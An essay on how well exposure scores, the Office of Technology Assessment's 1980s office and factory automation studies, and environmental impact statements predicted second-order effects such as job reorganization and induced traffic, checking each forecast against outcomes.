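OpenAI's economists now consider exposure alone "too blunt" to show which jobs will face disruption soon. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) also considers whether the work still needs a person, for legal, physical or personal reasons, and how elastic demand is. On this basis, 18% of US jobs are at higher risk of automation in the short term, 24% will reorganize and may shrink, 12% could grow, and 46% will see less change. Richmond found almost no correlation between exposure and elasticity, so neither can be used to estimate the other.

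But the elasticities are uncertain. GPT-5.4 estimated them by judging how much more people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. For teachers it gave values between 0.3 and 0.45, while a Wisconsin study that Richmond cites found 0.72. If a tool halves the labour, the contract example's formula gives an 18% fall in work with an elasticity of 0.72, and a fall of 32% to 38% with GPT-5.4's values. Richmond describes the estimates as rough indicators and says the four categories are not forecasts of job losses.

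### Frey and Osborne's 47%

An older measure of this kind can now be checked against what happened. *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. They met with machine-learning researchers and labelled 70 occupations by hand, according to whether computers could do all of the tasks. They then trained a statistical classifier on those labels, using nine O*NET variables that describe obstacles to automation, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and those above 70% counted as high risk.

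The figure is therefore the share of workers in occupations above a cut-off. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate, and their time frame was loose, perhaps a decade or two, but many readers took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. The result also depends heavily on assuming that everyone in an occupation does the same work. Tasks vary a lot within an occupation, and when Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers do in 2016, they arrived at 9% for the United States.

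The first of those two decades is over. US payrolls grew by about 20 million between 2013 and 2024. Employment of accountants and auditors (94% probability) grew by about a quarter in the ten years to 2023, and employment of restaurant cooks (96%) by about a third. Employment of telemarketers (99%) fell by more than half, although offshoring and people no longer answering unknown numbers may explain a good part of the drop. In 2021, Georgieff and Milanez of the OECD used a later risk measure derived from Frey and Osborne's and found that, across 21 countries, employment since 2012 had grown by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones.

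So the ranking contained some information about which occupations would grow slowly, but the 47% figure contained very little about how many jobs would disappear. The ranking also had a large error. It counted originality as an obstacle to automation, so it gave graphic designers an 8% chance of being automated and writers 4%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists logos, advertisements and written reports among the kinds of project that AI agents completed first. Frey and Osborne were wrong there about capability, which is the easiest link in the chain to assess.

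### A perfect score in an accountancy practice

Better measurement would remove that kind of error, so suppose a model wins every comparison in GDPval, including the accounting tasks. A small practice prepares annual accounts for 600 local businesses. If each set takes 404 minutes, the average for a GDPval task, the practice needs 4,040 hours of work a year.

The practice may not buy the model at all. Richmond found that in every broad category of job, ChatGPT use lagged behind what the technology could do, and a practice with loyal clients and a partner close to retirement has little reason to hurry. If it does buy the model, the hours it needs depend on whether anyone still checks the accounts. The model's score is perfect in both cases, but the practice needs 1,135 hours with the review time from GDPval and 45 with no review.

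Which of those two numbers is right will depend largely on who bears liability. Court reporters are, as Richmond points out, among the most exposed occupations on some measures, but the law in most jurisdictions requires a person to certify each transcript. A bank that lends to the practice's clients might likewise insist on a qualified accountant's signature. Even a perfect model would not remove the bank's reason for insisting, because accounts can be wrong when the client has hidden an invoice, and the bank will want someone to sue.

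The 1,135 hours are also different work from the 4,040, because they are spent reviewing accounts. The practice would want experienced staff to do that, while trainees used to learn the trade by preparing the accounts. The work may instead leave the practice. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analyzed more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users and found that 16.8% of work-related messages concerned tasks from someone else's occupation. A shop owner who can produce good accounts alone may stop paying an accountant.

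Other clients may ask for more. If all 600 businesses wanted accounts every quarter and each set still took as long to review, the practice would need 4,540 hours, more than it started with. The freelance market offers some evidence for both directions. AI-related projects on Upwork have larger budgets and involve more work, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, although clients who ask for AI may have had bigger projects to begin with.

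Researchers at UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Education, job history and client ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, and the posted hourly rate became a better one. Exposure scores might have led a reader to expect some change in those categories, but not that clients would start to care less about a freelancer's record and more about the price.

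### Scores as early warnings

Patwardhan and colleagues argue for measuring capability anyway. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so figures on adoption and growth arrive late. A capability score is available before most firms have adopted the technology, and there is no doubt about what produced it. This is a good argument about timing. A college that trains bookkeepers would rather know in 2026 that models match professionals on a day's bookkeeping than find out from its graduates in 2030, even if it can't use the score to work out how many places to cut.

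An early warning is more useful if capability grows steadily. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. That would make this year's scores a fair guide to next year's. Multimedia work may be different, since the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index almost quadrupled between February and July 2026.

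Richmond used OpenAI's own records to test whether exposure predicts adoption. ChatGPT use was about three times as high in the jobs at greatest risk of automation as in those facing less immediate pressure. The difference remained even where AI could perform similar tasks in both groups, so capability alone was a poor predictor of who used it.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) compared exposure with employment records from firms that use the payroll company ADP. Across all workers, employment trends in exposed and less exposed occupations have differed only modestly since ChatGPT's release. Among workers aged 22 to 25, who made up 7.4% of employment in the sample, the most exposed occupations have clearly diverged from the least exposed. Other causes could contribute to this correlation, but it is the kind of pattern that defenders of exposure scores would hope to see.

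However, the scores would not have identified those workers in advance. An exposure score applies to a whole occupation, so accountants aged 23 and 50 have the same score. Stanford's researchers also found that employment trends were related to how much people in an occupation used AI to automate tasks, but not to how much they used it to assist their own work. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric does not distinguish between these uses, and the records needed to tell them apart exist only after people start using the model.

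## The Office of Technology Assessment and its studies of automation

The US Congress once had its own staff, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), to study the kind of wider effects that system cards leave out. OTA received its first funds for 1974 and closed in 1995, after about 750 studies on subjects including acid rain, health care and lie detectors. Two of the studies dealt with computers in offices and factories, and their forecasts are now old enough to check.

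### What Congress asked for

The U.S. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment through *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* to help it identify the "existing and probable impacts" of technology. According to the findings in the U.S. Code's *2 USC 471*, Congress wanted policymakers to anticipate and understand a technology's physical, biological, economic, social and political effects before they acted. Any extended description of social or political effects has to include second-order adaptation. Joseph Coates, an early member of the staff, made this explicit when he defined technology assessment as a study that emphasizes "unintended, indirect, or delayed" effects.

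A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans, half of them from each chamber, decided whether to approve it. The staff then recruited an advisory panel, hired contractors, held workshops and sent drafts to outside reviewers. A full assessment commonly took one to two years. It ended with a list of policy options, and the staff did not recommend one over another. In its last full year, the office could employ up to 143 permanent staff and had a budget of $21.9 million.

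### The study of office automation

In the early 1980s, about 45 million Americans worked in offices. A Senate committee and a House committee wanted to know how many of those jobs would remain as offices adopted computers, what skills they would require, and whether they would be better or worse. The Office of Technology Assessment responded with *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985).

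Vary Coates directed the study with a staff of seven, including herself. The sixteen members of the advisory panel came from computer makers such as IBM, the AFL-CIO union federation, an insurance company, and Nine to Five, an association of working women. One panel member chaired the American Bar Association's committee on law office technology. The staff commissioned research, interviewed executives, and had researchers follow several workplaces as they automated. The twelve chapters cover employment, training, job content, health, data security, working from home, work sent abroad, government offices, small businesses, and the position of women and minorities.

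The staff organized all this with a model that Joseph and Vary Coates developed, which divides the effects of a new technology into substitution, adaptation and transformation. Substitution happens when an organization uses the technology to do its existing work. Productivity may even fall at this stage, because the procedures still suit the old tools. In adaptation, managers and workers change the procedures, responsibilities and pay. Transformation happens when the organization does things that were impossible or too expensive before. For example, computers let insurance companies bill their customers every month or quarter instead of once a year, which encouraged people on lower wages to buy insurance.

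The workplace studies recorded changes that no test of the equipment would have found. At a factory that made aircraft instruments, a new computer system scheduled production. Supervisors on the factory floor had handled exceptions themselves, but now they had to ask office staff for permission to override the schedule. Because senior managers still judged performance by the dollar value of each month's output, managers scrambled towards the end of the month to bypass the system and push through valuable orders that had low priority.

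Office of Technology Assessment staff also described earlier research at a Wall Street law firm, where legal secretaries lost their typing to a word-processing pool and their legal tasks to paralegals. The word processor explains only the first change. The firm moved the legal tasks because it could bill clients for a paralegal's time but had to treat a secretary's time as overhead. Forecasting the future of legal secretaries would therefore have required knowing how law firms bill their clients.

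### Four forecasts of office employment

The number of office jobs depends on how much information offices handle and how much labour each unit of information takes. The staff were confident that the volume would rise and the labour per unit would fall, but they called the net effect on jobs "a judgment call". The outcome in the contract example also depended on the relative size of these two changes.

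The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed three outside forecasts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the government's main source of employment figures, projected the growth of each industry and then gave each occupation roughly its usual share of the industry's jobs. Its analysts made some adjustments for technology, but an occupation still tended to grow if its industries did. In the Bureau's middle scenario, clerical jobs grew by 26% between 1982 and 1995. The Bureau assumed that no technological change would affect the employment of accountants, although spreadsheet software was already in use.

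Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University used a table of what each industry buys from the others, and estimated how much labour computers would save in each kind of work. In their scenario of rapid automation, a given amount of secretarial and typing work would need 45% as much labour in 2000 as in 1977. The volume of that work would have to grow to 2.2 times its 1977 level to keep employment steady. They expected clerical workers' share of all jobs to fall from 17.8% in 1978 to 11.4% in 2000.

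Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology looked at the tasks clerks did in insurance and banking and asked industry experts which ones computers would take over. They predicted that between 1980 and 2000 clerical employment would fall by 22% in insurance and 10% in banking.

The Office of Technology Assessment criticized all three. Its staff thought the Bureau's method badly underestimated technological change, that Leontief and Duchin had ignored imports, and that the Georgia researchers had chosen their growth rates arbitrarily. They did not build their own model, but judged it most likely that the number of office jobs would grow more slowly and then fall "from some peak in the 1990s". In the same chapter's conclusion they were more cautious, writing only that some decline could begin by 2000.

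The table compares these forecasts with the Bureau's later household surveys. The comparison is rough, because the Bureau redrew its occupational categories in 1983.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: all jobs, 1982–95 | 25% rise | About 25% rise |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics: clerical jobs, 1982–95 | 26% rise | 12% to 15% rise, depending on whether cashiers count |
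| Leontief and Duchin: clerical share of jobs in 2000 | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| Leontief and Duchin: managers' share in 2000 | 7.2% | 14.6% |
| Leontief and Duchin: professionals' share in 2000 | 19.8% | About 19% |
| Office of Technology Assessment: clerical jobs | Slower growth, then perhaps a fall by 2000 | 12% rise from 1984 to 2000, against 29% for all jobs |

OTA's staff were right about clerical work, at least in direction. The number of clerical workers rose from 16.7 million in 1984 to about 18.7 million in 2000, with most of that growth before 1990, and fell only after 2000. The staff were also right to criticize the Bureau, which forecast the total number of jobs almost exactly but expected about twice as much clerical growth as there was.

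The OTA staff were wrong about office jobs as a whole. The number of managers rose from about 10.8 million in 1983 to 19.8 million in 2000, and the number of professionals also grew much faster than total employment. Some of the new managers probably had only a new title, but that can't account for nine million people. The staff had also worried about rising structural unemployment, but in 2000 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, the lowest in three decades.

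The Bureau's forecast for accountants shows why a good score can mislead. The Bureau projected that the number of accountants and auditors would rise 40% by 1995, and it grew by more than 40% between 1983 and 2000. But the assumption about technology was false, because spreadsheets took over much of the profession's arithmetic. Businesses seem to have wanted much more financial analysis once it became cheap, and the Bureau's method did not account for that.

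### Which predictions of reorganization held

The staff's safest predictions were about the spread of equipment. They expected nearly every office to have a computer by the mid-1990s, with at least one terminal for every two or three office workers. They also expected offices to link their computers into networks. The share of American workers who used a computer at work rose from a quarter in 1984 to about half by 1997. According to Arulampalam's record, *The American Workplace in the Information Age* (1986), Vary Coates said in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that year that office automation was a fundamental transformation and not a marginal improvement, and she was plainly right about that.

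The staff were half right in predicting that computers would let each manager supervise more people, so that companies could remove layers of management. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf later studied more than 300 large American companies from 1986 to 1998. They found that the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to seven, while the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter. Companies did become flatter near the top, but the economy still employed many more managers.

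OTA's forecast of which clerical jobs would disappear first was less accurate. Its staff reasoned that automation threatens narrow jobs most, because a machine can take over everything the worker does. They therefore considered typists at risk, but expected general secretaries, who type for only part of the day, to have more time for other duties. The number of typists did collapse, but the number of secretaries also fell, from about 3.9 million in 1983 to 2.6 million in 2000. Data entry is one of the narrowest office jobs, yet the number of data-entry keyers increased from roughly 320,000 in 1982 to about half a million.

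Adaptation explains the change in secretarial employment better than substitution does. Managers and professionals began to type their own letters on word processors, so one secretary could serve several of them, even though word processors could not answer the telephone or keep the diary. The staff noted in their own research that one secretary for each boss was already giving way to one for every three to five, but they did not work out what this meant for the number of jobs. An exposure score that counted only the secretary's automatable tasks would not have captured this effect either.

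The staff expected scanners, speech recognition and direct links between computers to remove most of the typing from data entry. All of these technologies arrived, some late, while the amount of data organizations wanted to store kept growing. Some of the new keyers may also have been typists whose job title had changed.

The OTA staff's forecast that firms would rely more on part-time and temporary workers was partly right. Temporary-help agencies employed about 2.6 million people in 2000, more than twice as many as in 1990. But by 2000 the share of workers who were part-time because they could not find full-time work had fallen well below its 1984 level of 5.7%. A strong labour market let more people choose between part-time and full-time work, a choice the staff had feared they would lose.

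Several other predictions are too hedged to score. On skills, the staff concluded that managers could use computers to make jobs either narrow and repetitive or broader and more interesting. No outcome could have contradicted this conclusion, but it was still useful to Congress. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane later studied a bank that introduced the same image-processing technology in two departments. Managers split the work into narrower jobs in one department and combined it into broader jobs in the other.

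The summary states that home-based clerical work "could increase significantly in the next few years", without giving a number or a date. The census counted about 4.2 million Americans working mainly at home in 2000, up from 2.2 million in 1980, but these figures include farmers and shopkeepers as well as clerks. The staff also wrote that work sent abroad could expand considerably, and that it would probably stop expanding if computers reduced the need for data entry. Both statements are reasonable, but they would have been little help to a reader who had to plan for one outcome or the other.

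### Factories

OTA's *Computerized Manufacturing Automation*, published in April 1984, covered robots, computer-aided design and computer-controlled machine tools. The staff concluded that these technologies were unlikely to cause significant net unemployment nationally in the near term but could worsen unemployment in regions that depended on manufacturing, such as the Great Lakes states. They expected demand to shift from production workers towards engineers and technicians.

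The national forecast proved correct. Manufacturing employed roughly 18 million people in 1984 and a little over 17 million in 2000. The steep losses came in the following decade, when competition from China was also a major cause. The staff also predicted that white-collar workers would "constitute a larger proportion of manufacturing employment", and the Office of Technology Assessment repeated those words in 1985. But payroll records show that workers outside production made up about three in ten manufacturing employees in both 1984 and 2000.

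One likely reason is that manufacturers bought more of their accounting, computing and office support from other companies, whose employees count as service workers. If so, the work shifted as the staff expected, but it also moved outside manufacturing, so it no longer appeared in the figures they would have used to check.

### The closure in 1995

Republicans promised to cut spending, including spending on Congress itself, and won both chambers in the 1994 elections. They withdrew the office's funding the following year. A law of 19 November 1995 provided up to 60 more days' pay for the office's dismissed employees, according to the U.S. Code's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*.

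Critics had complained about the office for years. In his 1980 book *Fat City*, the journalist Donald Lambro called it an unnecessary agency that duplicated work done elsewhere in government. Congress already had the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions, and the General Accounting Office, which audits government programs, and it could commission studies from the National Academy of Sciences. Critics also said a study could take two years and arrive after the vote it was supposed to inform. Some Republicans thought the staff were biased against their party, particularly after the office's studies in the 1980s cast doubt on whether President Reagan's missile defence plan would work.

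Defenders replied that none of the other bodies did the same job. The Congressional Research Service mostly summarized existing knowledge, while the National Academy usually looked for a consensus among scientists and recommended a course of action. Defenders said the office's staff gave testimony and briefings during studies, so committees did not have to wait for the final report. Both parties had equal votes on the board that approved the studies. Defenders also credited the office's review of a computer purchase by the Social Security Administration with saving several hundred million dollars, enough to fund the office for more than a decade. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, warned that Congress was cutting itself off from unbiased knowledge about science and technology.

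The charge of duplication was the weakest. *Automation of America's Offices* drew on the Bureau's projections and the General Accounting Office's audit of them, but neither body had looked at how a law firm divides its work. The complaint about speed was fairer, although speed mattered less for a 15-year forecast than for a bill due in the spring. The charge of bias is harder to judge. A balanced board can stop one party from choosing all the subjects, but either party may still reject findings it dislikes.

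### The successor and the attempts at revival

Congress asked the General Accounting Office, since renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to run a small pilot programme in technology assessment in 2002. In January 2019 the GAO set up a permanent science and technology team with 49 staff, which has since grown to more than 100.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has published several reports on generative AI, covering how the technology works, its commercial uses, and how developers train and test their models. Its April 2025 report covered environmental and human effects. In it, GAO noted that generative AI may displace workers, but the five main risks it listed were unsafe systems, poor data privacy, weak cybersecurity, unintentional bias and lack of accountability. GAO also found definitive statements difficult to make, because the technology was changing quickly and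 private developers did not disclose some key technical information.

In another GAO report, *Workforce Automation* (2019), staff found that the government lacked the data to track how advanced technologies affect jobs, and they recommended that the Department of Labor develop ways to do so. The Office of Technology Assessment had reached nearly the same conclusion in its 1985 study. It warned that the official occupational categories reflected old technologies, that census data were out of date by the time anyone could analyse them, and that no agency had both the duty and the resources to combine technological and employment forecasting. Its staff asked Congress to improve monitoring because they did not trust anyone's forecasts, including their own.

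Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen OTA simply by funding it. In 2019, House Democrats included $6 million for this in a spending bill, but the final budget left it out. Later that year, the National Academy of Public Administration completed a review ordered by Congress and recommended investing more in the GAO and the Congressional Research Service. Andrew Yang, then running for president, promised not to sign any budget that left OTA out. In 2022, the writer Jamie Susskind argued for bringing OTA back to give Congress expertise on AI and online privacy.

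### What would carry over to AI

The breadth of OTA's studies would be the easiest feature to copy. OTA started with a question from Congress about work and looked for evidence wherever it could find it. A similar team today could visit law firms that use AI and ask who checks the drafts, who still trains juniors, and which hours the firm can bill. The team might find the billing rule that determines whose job changes, though it could not reliably forecast employment from these visits.

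Independence would also help. OTA did not sell computers, and its panel included both people who did and unions whose members had to use them. A developer that studies the effects of its own model on jobs will find it harder to convince either side. But OTA depended on Congress for all its money, and it closed within a year of losing the majority's support. Access to experts might also be harder to arrange now. In 1985 the staff could learn a lot about word processors from anyone who owned one, but a few companies hold much of the important information about AI models.

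Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so a two-year assessment of either would describe a model that few people still used. The 1985 study avoided this problem because it covered a whole class of technology, and its staff did not have to start again whenever IBM released a new computer. Billing rules, professional licences and career ladders change more slowly than models, so a team could update its chapter on capabilities every few months and still take a year over the chapters on institutions.

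The lack of follow-up did more damage, and it would have been easy to fix. OTA had no routine for returning to its forecasts, and it closed five years before the end of the period covered by *Automation of America's Offices*. The Bureau kept counting secretaries throughout. Comparing its counts with the forecast in 1990 and 1995 would have shown that secretaries' jobs were disappearing and keyers' jobs were not, while there was still time to change the advice given to students and training colleges. Regular checks would also have pushed the staff to put numbers and dates in their forecasts.

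### Constructive technology assessment

Some people concluded that forecasting was the wrong aim. In the mid-1980s, Dutch policymakers and researchers began to develop constructive technology assessment, which is meant to influence a technology's design while developers are still working on it. Some of the early work on this approach took place at a technology assessment organization that the Dutch government founded in 1986 and that became the Rathenau Institute in 1994.

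Johan Schot and Arie Rip, two of the main theorists of constructive technology assessment, argued that developers, users and regulators keep shaping a technology's effects. An assessor who predicts the effects of a finished design therefore leaves out what people can still change. In constructive assessment, developers meet users and other affected groups early, hear what they expect and fear, change the design, and repeat the process as they learn more. This approach responds to the Collingridge dilemma by relying on many small corrections instead of one good prediction.

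The developer of a contract-drafting tool might bring together partners, trainees, clients and insurers before settling the design. Trainees might ask for a mode that makes them attempt a clause before seeing the model's version, and insurers might ask for a record of who checked each draft. The developer could add both within weeks, without forecasting how many lawyers there will be in ten years.

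The method has limits, because powerful participants can dominate the meetings and a developer can ignore what it hears if a rival is about to release a competing product. Participants also can't control what happens across a whole market. A firm may sincerely promise to keep training juniors, then stop when its competitors cut their prices. The trainees who lose their places may also work for firms that never attended.

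## Environmental impact statements and the prediction of induced growth

The Office of Technology Assessment only advised Congress, which could ignore its studies. Federal agencies, however, have been bound by the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) since President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. Before an agency builds a dam, funds a highway or licenses a pipeline that would significantly affect the environment, it has to publish an environmental impact statement that predicts the consequences. For most of the period from 1979 to 2025, the agency was also legally required to predict how people would adapt to the project, for example by building houses along a new road. Researchers have since checked some of these forecasts.

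### How an agency writes a statement

Under the regulations that applied until 2025, an agency began with scoping, in which it announced the project and asked the public, local governments and other agencies which issues it should study. The agency then wrote a draft that compared its proposal with reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and predicted the effects of each. The public had at least 45 days to comment. The agency answered the comments in a final statement and published its decision at least 30 days later.

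Kukowski explains in *Indirect Effects* that an environmental impact statement is meant to inform both the agency's decision and the public's part in it. An agency can approve a harmful project as long as it has described the harm properly. If it hasn't, opponents can sue, and a judge can send the statement back to the agency.

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, issued the regulations in 1978. They define direct effects as those that happen at the same time and place as the project. Indirect effects, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (1998), come "later in time or farther removed in distance, but are still reasonably foreseeable". Examples include growth-inducing effects and "induced changes in the pattern of land use, population density or growth rate". All of these result from people's responses to the project, so they are second-order adaptation.

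Economic and social effects did not require a statement by themselves, and an agency had to discuss them only when they were tied to effects on the natural or physical environment. A bypassed town's loss of trade would not have required a statement on its own, but new houses beside a highway counted because they covered farmland and sent sewage into rivers.

As early as 1975, a federal appeals court required forecasts of growth. California's highway department wanted to build an interchange in farmland near the city of Davis and had decided that the project needed no environmental impact statement, although the interchange was meant to attract industry. The city sued, and the court ruled in its favor.

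### A wider road and the traffic it attracts

Roads are the best-studied case of induced growth. When a state adds a lane, trips become faster at first. Some residents then drive more often or further, firms send out more trucks, and people move to places that used to be too far from work. The extra driving that results from the extra capacity is called induced travel, as CGO explains in *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion?*

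*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) provides the standard estimate of the size of induced traffic. Duranton and Turner used data on roads and traffic in 228 American metropolitan areas for 1983, 1993 and 2003. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may build more roads where they expect more traffic. They therefore also used three sets of earlier routes: the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, the railways of 1898, and the paths of explorers from the sixteenth century to 1850. These routes help predict where the highways are now, but the people who chose them weren't responding to traffic in 1983 or later.

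This method gives an elasticity of traffic with respect to interstate capacity of 1.03, so 10% more lane-kilometres lead to about 10% more driving. The elasticity is probably slightly lower for other kinds of road. The new traffic comes from residents' driving, commercial traffic and migration, with little diverted from other roads.

Suppose a highway carries 100,000 trips a day, each covering 20 miles in 30 minutes, and the state widens it by 20%. If traffic stays the same, each trip will take 25 minutes.

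| | Traffic held fixed | Some traffic returns | Elasticity of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 100,000 | 110,000 | 120,000 |
| Minutes per trip | 25 | 28 | 30 |
| Time benefit, hours per day | 8,333 | 3,500 | 0 |
| Extra vehicle-miles per day | 0 | 200,000 | 400,000 |

In the middle column, each existing trip is two minutes shorter. The 10,000 new trips count for one minute each on average, because some of the new drivers would have made the trip to save a few seconds and others only to save nearly two minutes. A planner who assumes traffic stays fixed overstates the benefit by a factor of 2.4. In the last column, there are as many cars per lane as before the widening, so drivers save no time.

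The same planner would probably get the direction of the effect on air quality wrong. Assuming that traffic stays fixed, the planner would predict less pollution because cars spend less time in queues. But with an elasticity of one, people drive 400,000 more miles a day, which adds 160 tonnes of carbon dioxide daily at a typical 400 grams per mile.

The widening still has value in that case, because the new trips take people to jobs and customers. Part of that value may go to whoever owns land near the highway. But these benefits differ from the shorter commute predicted in the impact statement, and many of them go to different people.

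In 1997, a federal judge in Illinois rejected the environmental impact statement for a toll road south-west of Chicago because it assumed the same growth with and without the road. Such rulings did not produce a consistent practice. *Growth-Induced Land Development Caused by Highway and Other Projects* (Mandelker, 2013) found that courts had paid limited attention to the regulations' tests of causation and foreseeability. Several reports had recommended that agencies first screen each highway for its likely effect on growth, but the agencies in the cases it reviewed had not done so.

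Since 2020, California's highway department has estimated induced driving with a University of California, Davis calculator that uses an elasticity of 1 for interstates and 0.75 for other major roads. For the invented highway, the calculator would give the figures in the last column of the table.

As with contracts, this elasticity describes how customers behave, here drivers. Transport researchers know it because hundreds of cities have added similar lanes over decades and public agencies counted the cars. But it is an average for all the interstates in a metropolitan area, and a widened road in a shrinking town may stay empty.

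### What the audits found

Induced travel is an unusually regular kind of adaptation, so it is weak evidence of how well agencies predict in general. Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher compared a range of predictions in environmental impact statements with what happened after American projects went ahead. They drew a random sample of 150 statements from 1974 to 1978 and chose 29 for fieldwork, whose subjects included dams, highways, power plants, forest plans and housing projects. Culhane described the work in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987).

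Those 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter included a number, and just one gave a numerical probability. The researchers looked for evidence on 239 of the predicted effects and found adequate quantitative data for 53% of them. They judged the rest from documents, interviews, or whether the agency had done what it promised.

They ranked each outcome from 4 (a close match with the forecast) to 1 (an outcome that contradicted the forecast, or harm that the agency had missed or badly understated). The table compares their audit with two later ones, from Australia and the United Kingdom. Ralf Buckley reported the Australian results in a 1991 journal article, and *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) covered the United Kingdom.

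| | United States | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 239 effects from 29 statements | More than 300 predictions | 865 predictions from 28 projects |
| Scoring rule | Four ranks | Ratio of predicted to actual size | Accurate, nearly accurate or inaccurate |
| How much was testable | Adequate numbers for 53% of effects | Adequate monitoring data for 3% of statements | 56% of predictions |
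| Accuracy | 27% close, 6% contradicted | 44% on average | 79% of testable predictions accurate or nearly so |

The American result overstates the accuracy of the forecasts. Only 15 outcomes contradicted their forecasts, but another 64 matched mainly because the forecast was vague. For example, officials wrote that the schools had room for the additional students from a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, a forecast that local enrolment could not have contradicted by falling or doubling.

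Buckley's stricter score divides the smaller of the predicted and actual numbers by the larger. At one aluminium smelter, the statement predicted 1,500 construction workers and the number reached 2,500, so the prediction was 60% accurate. The average was 44%, a score at which the larger number is more than twice the smaller. Accuracy averaged 33% when the actual impact was more severe than predicted and 53% otherwise. The 3% of statements that he could test came mostly from large, controversial projects, and the companies that ran them supplied the data.

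No audit scored adaptation separately. The closest category is economic effects, which had the lowest average score in the American audit, 2.51, while social effects had the highest, 3.00. That gap is small compared with the spread of the scores, but the economic forecasts were more often too high than too low. The effect was smaller than forecast or too faint to detect in 20 of the 65 economic cases, and larger in only five.

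One of the worst economic forecasts concerned a harbour near Boston. The Army Corps of Engineers justified deepening the channel by predicting that shippers would switch to fewer, deeper-draught tankers. The channel reached the predicted depth, but the number of deep-draught ships using the harbour fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25, and the number of small tankers rose. A power station that had taken most of the deep-draught tankers closed just as the work finished.

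Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted effects, and Culhane's team found three. These low counts are encouraging, but a statement that mentions nearly everything will seldom miss an effect completely. Long chains of effects are easier to miss. The assessment of the James Bay hydroelectric scheme in Quebec failed to predict a chain of changes that raised mercury levels in fish and poisoned indigenous people who ate the fish.

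Economic promises deserve particular scrutiny because they help get projects approved. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) examined the economic benefits that companies had predicted for coal mines in British Columbia. The paper notes that officials often accept environmental harm in return for such benefits, but hardly anyone checks whether the benefits arrive.

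### Monitoring after approval

NEPA does not generally require agencies to compare their predictions with what happened. Follow-up has also been limited in other countries. Dipper (1998), in *Monitoring and Post-auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment*, found that such comparisons were not widespread. According to *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EA*, people rarely follow up on projects, and when they do, they rarely do it well. A developer with a single project gains little from learning how wrong its forecast was.

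Some governments have made monitoring part of project approval. Since 1989, California has required agencies to adopt a monitoring or reporting programme for the safeguards they impose, and the agencies can stop work or fine developers who ignore those safeguards. In 1990, Hong Kong introduced a monitoring system with three thresholds for major projects. The first gives an early warning, the second requires action before the impact reaches its limit, and the third triggers a response the developer agreed to in advance.

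Ecologists developed a more ambitious version, adaptive management, because they doubted that anyone could predict an ecosystem well. As Gullett (2000) explains in *The Precautionary Principle in Australia*, managers treat each intervention as a hypothesis and change what they do based on the results. A fisheries agency might set a quota for three years, predict the size of the stock, and cut the quota if the count falls short of the prediction.

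Preliminary results from six projects in Western Australia suggest that this can work even when the forecasts are poor. Managers there dealt with many impacts whether or not the assessment had predicted them accurately. The sample is small, but the results are consistent with Culhane's finding that agencies in his sample generally kept their promises to reduce harm. Identifying a problem and assigning someone to monitor it may matter more than predicting its size.

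Monitoring is less useful for growth along a road. A state can count the cars every year and toll the road if there are too many, but it can't easily remove the houses that people have built around the exits. Adaptive management suits decisions that an agency can adjust in steps, such as quotas, tolls and water releases from a dam.

### The 2025 ruling

Federal agencies now have a much weaker duty to predict induced growth. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations in April 2025, after nearly half a century of amendments. In May, the Supreme Court decided Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Federal Agency Review Under NEPA* notes that the opinion never mentions the regulations, although the lower court relied on them.

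The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, wrote an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages for a proposed railway. A Colorado county and several environmental groups argued that it should also have studied the drilling that the railway would encourage in Utah and the refining of the oil elsewhere. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 (Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025, *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*).

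Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an environmental impact statement "need not address the effects of separate projects" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Upholds Broad Agency Discretion*, 2025). This applies even to projects the agency can foresee. One of his examples was a housing development that someone might later build near a highway, the kind of growth the 1978 regulations had required agencies to consider. He also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about what to study.

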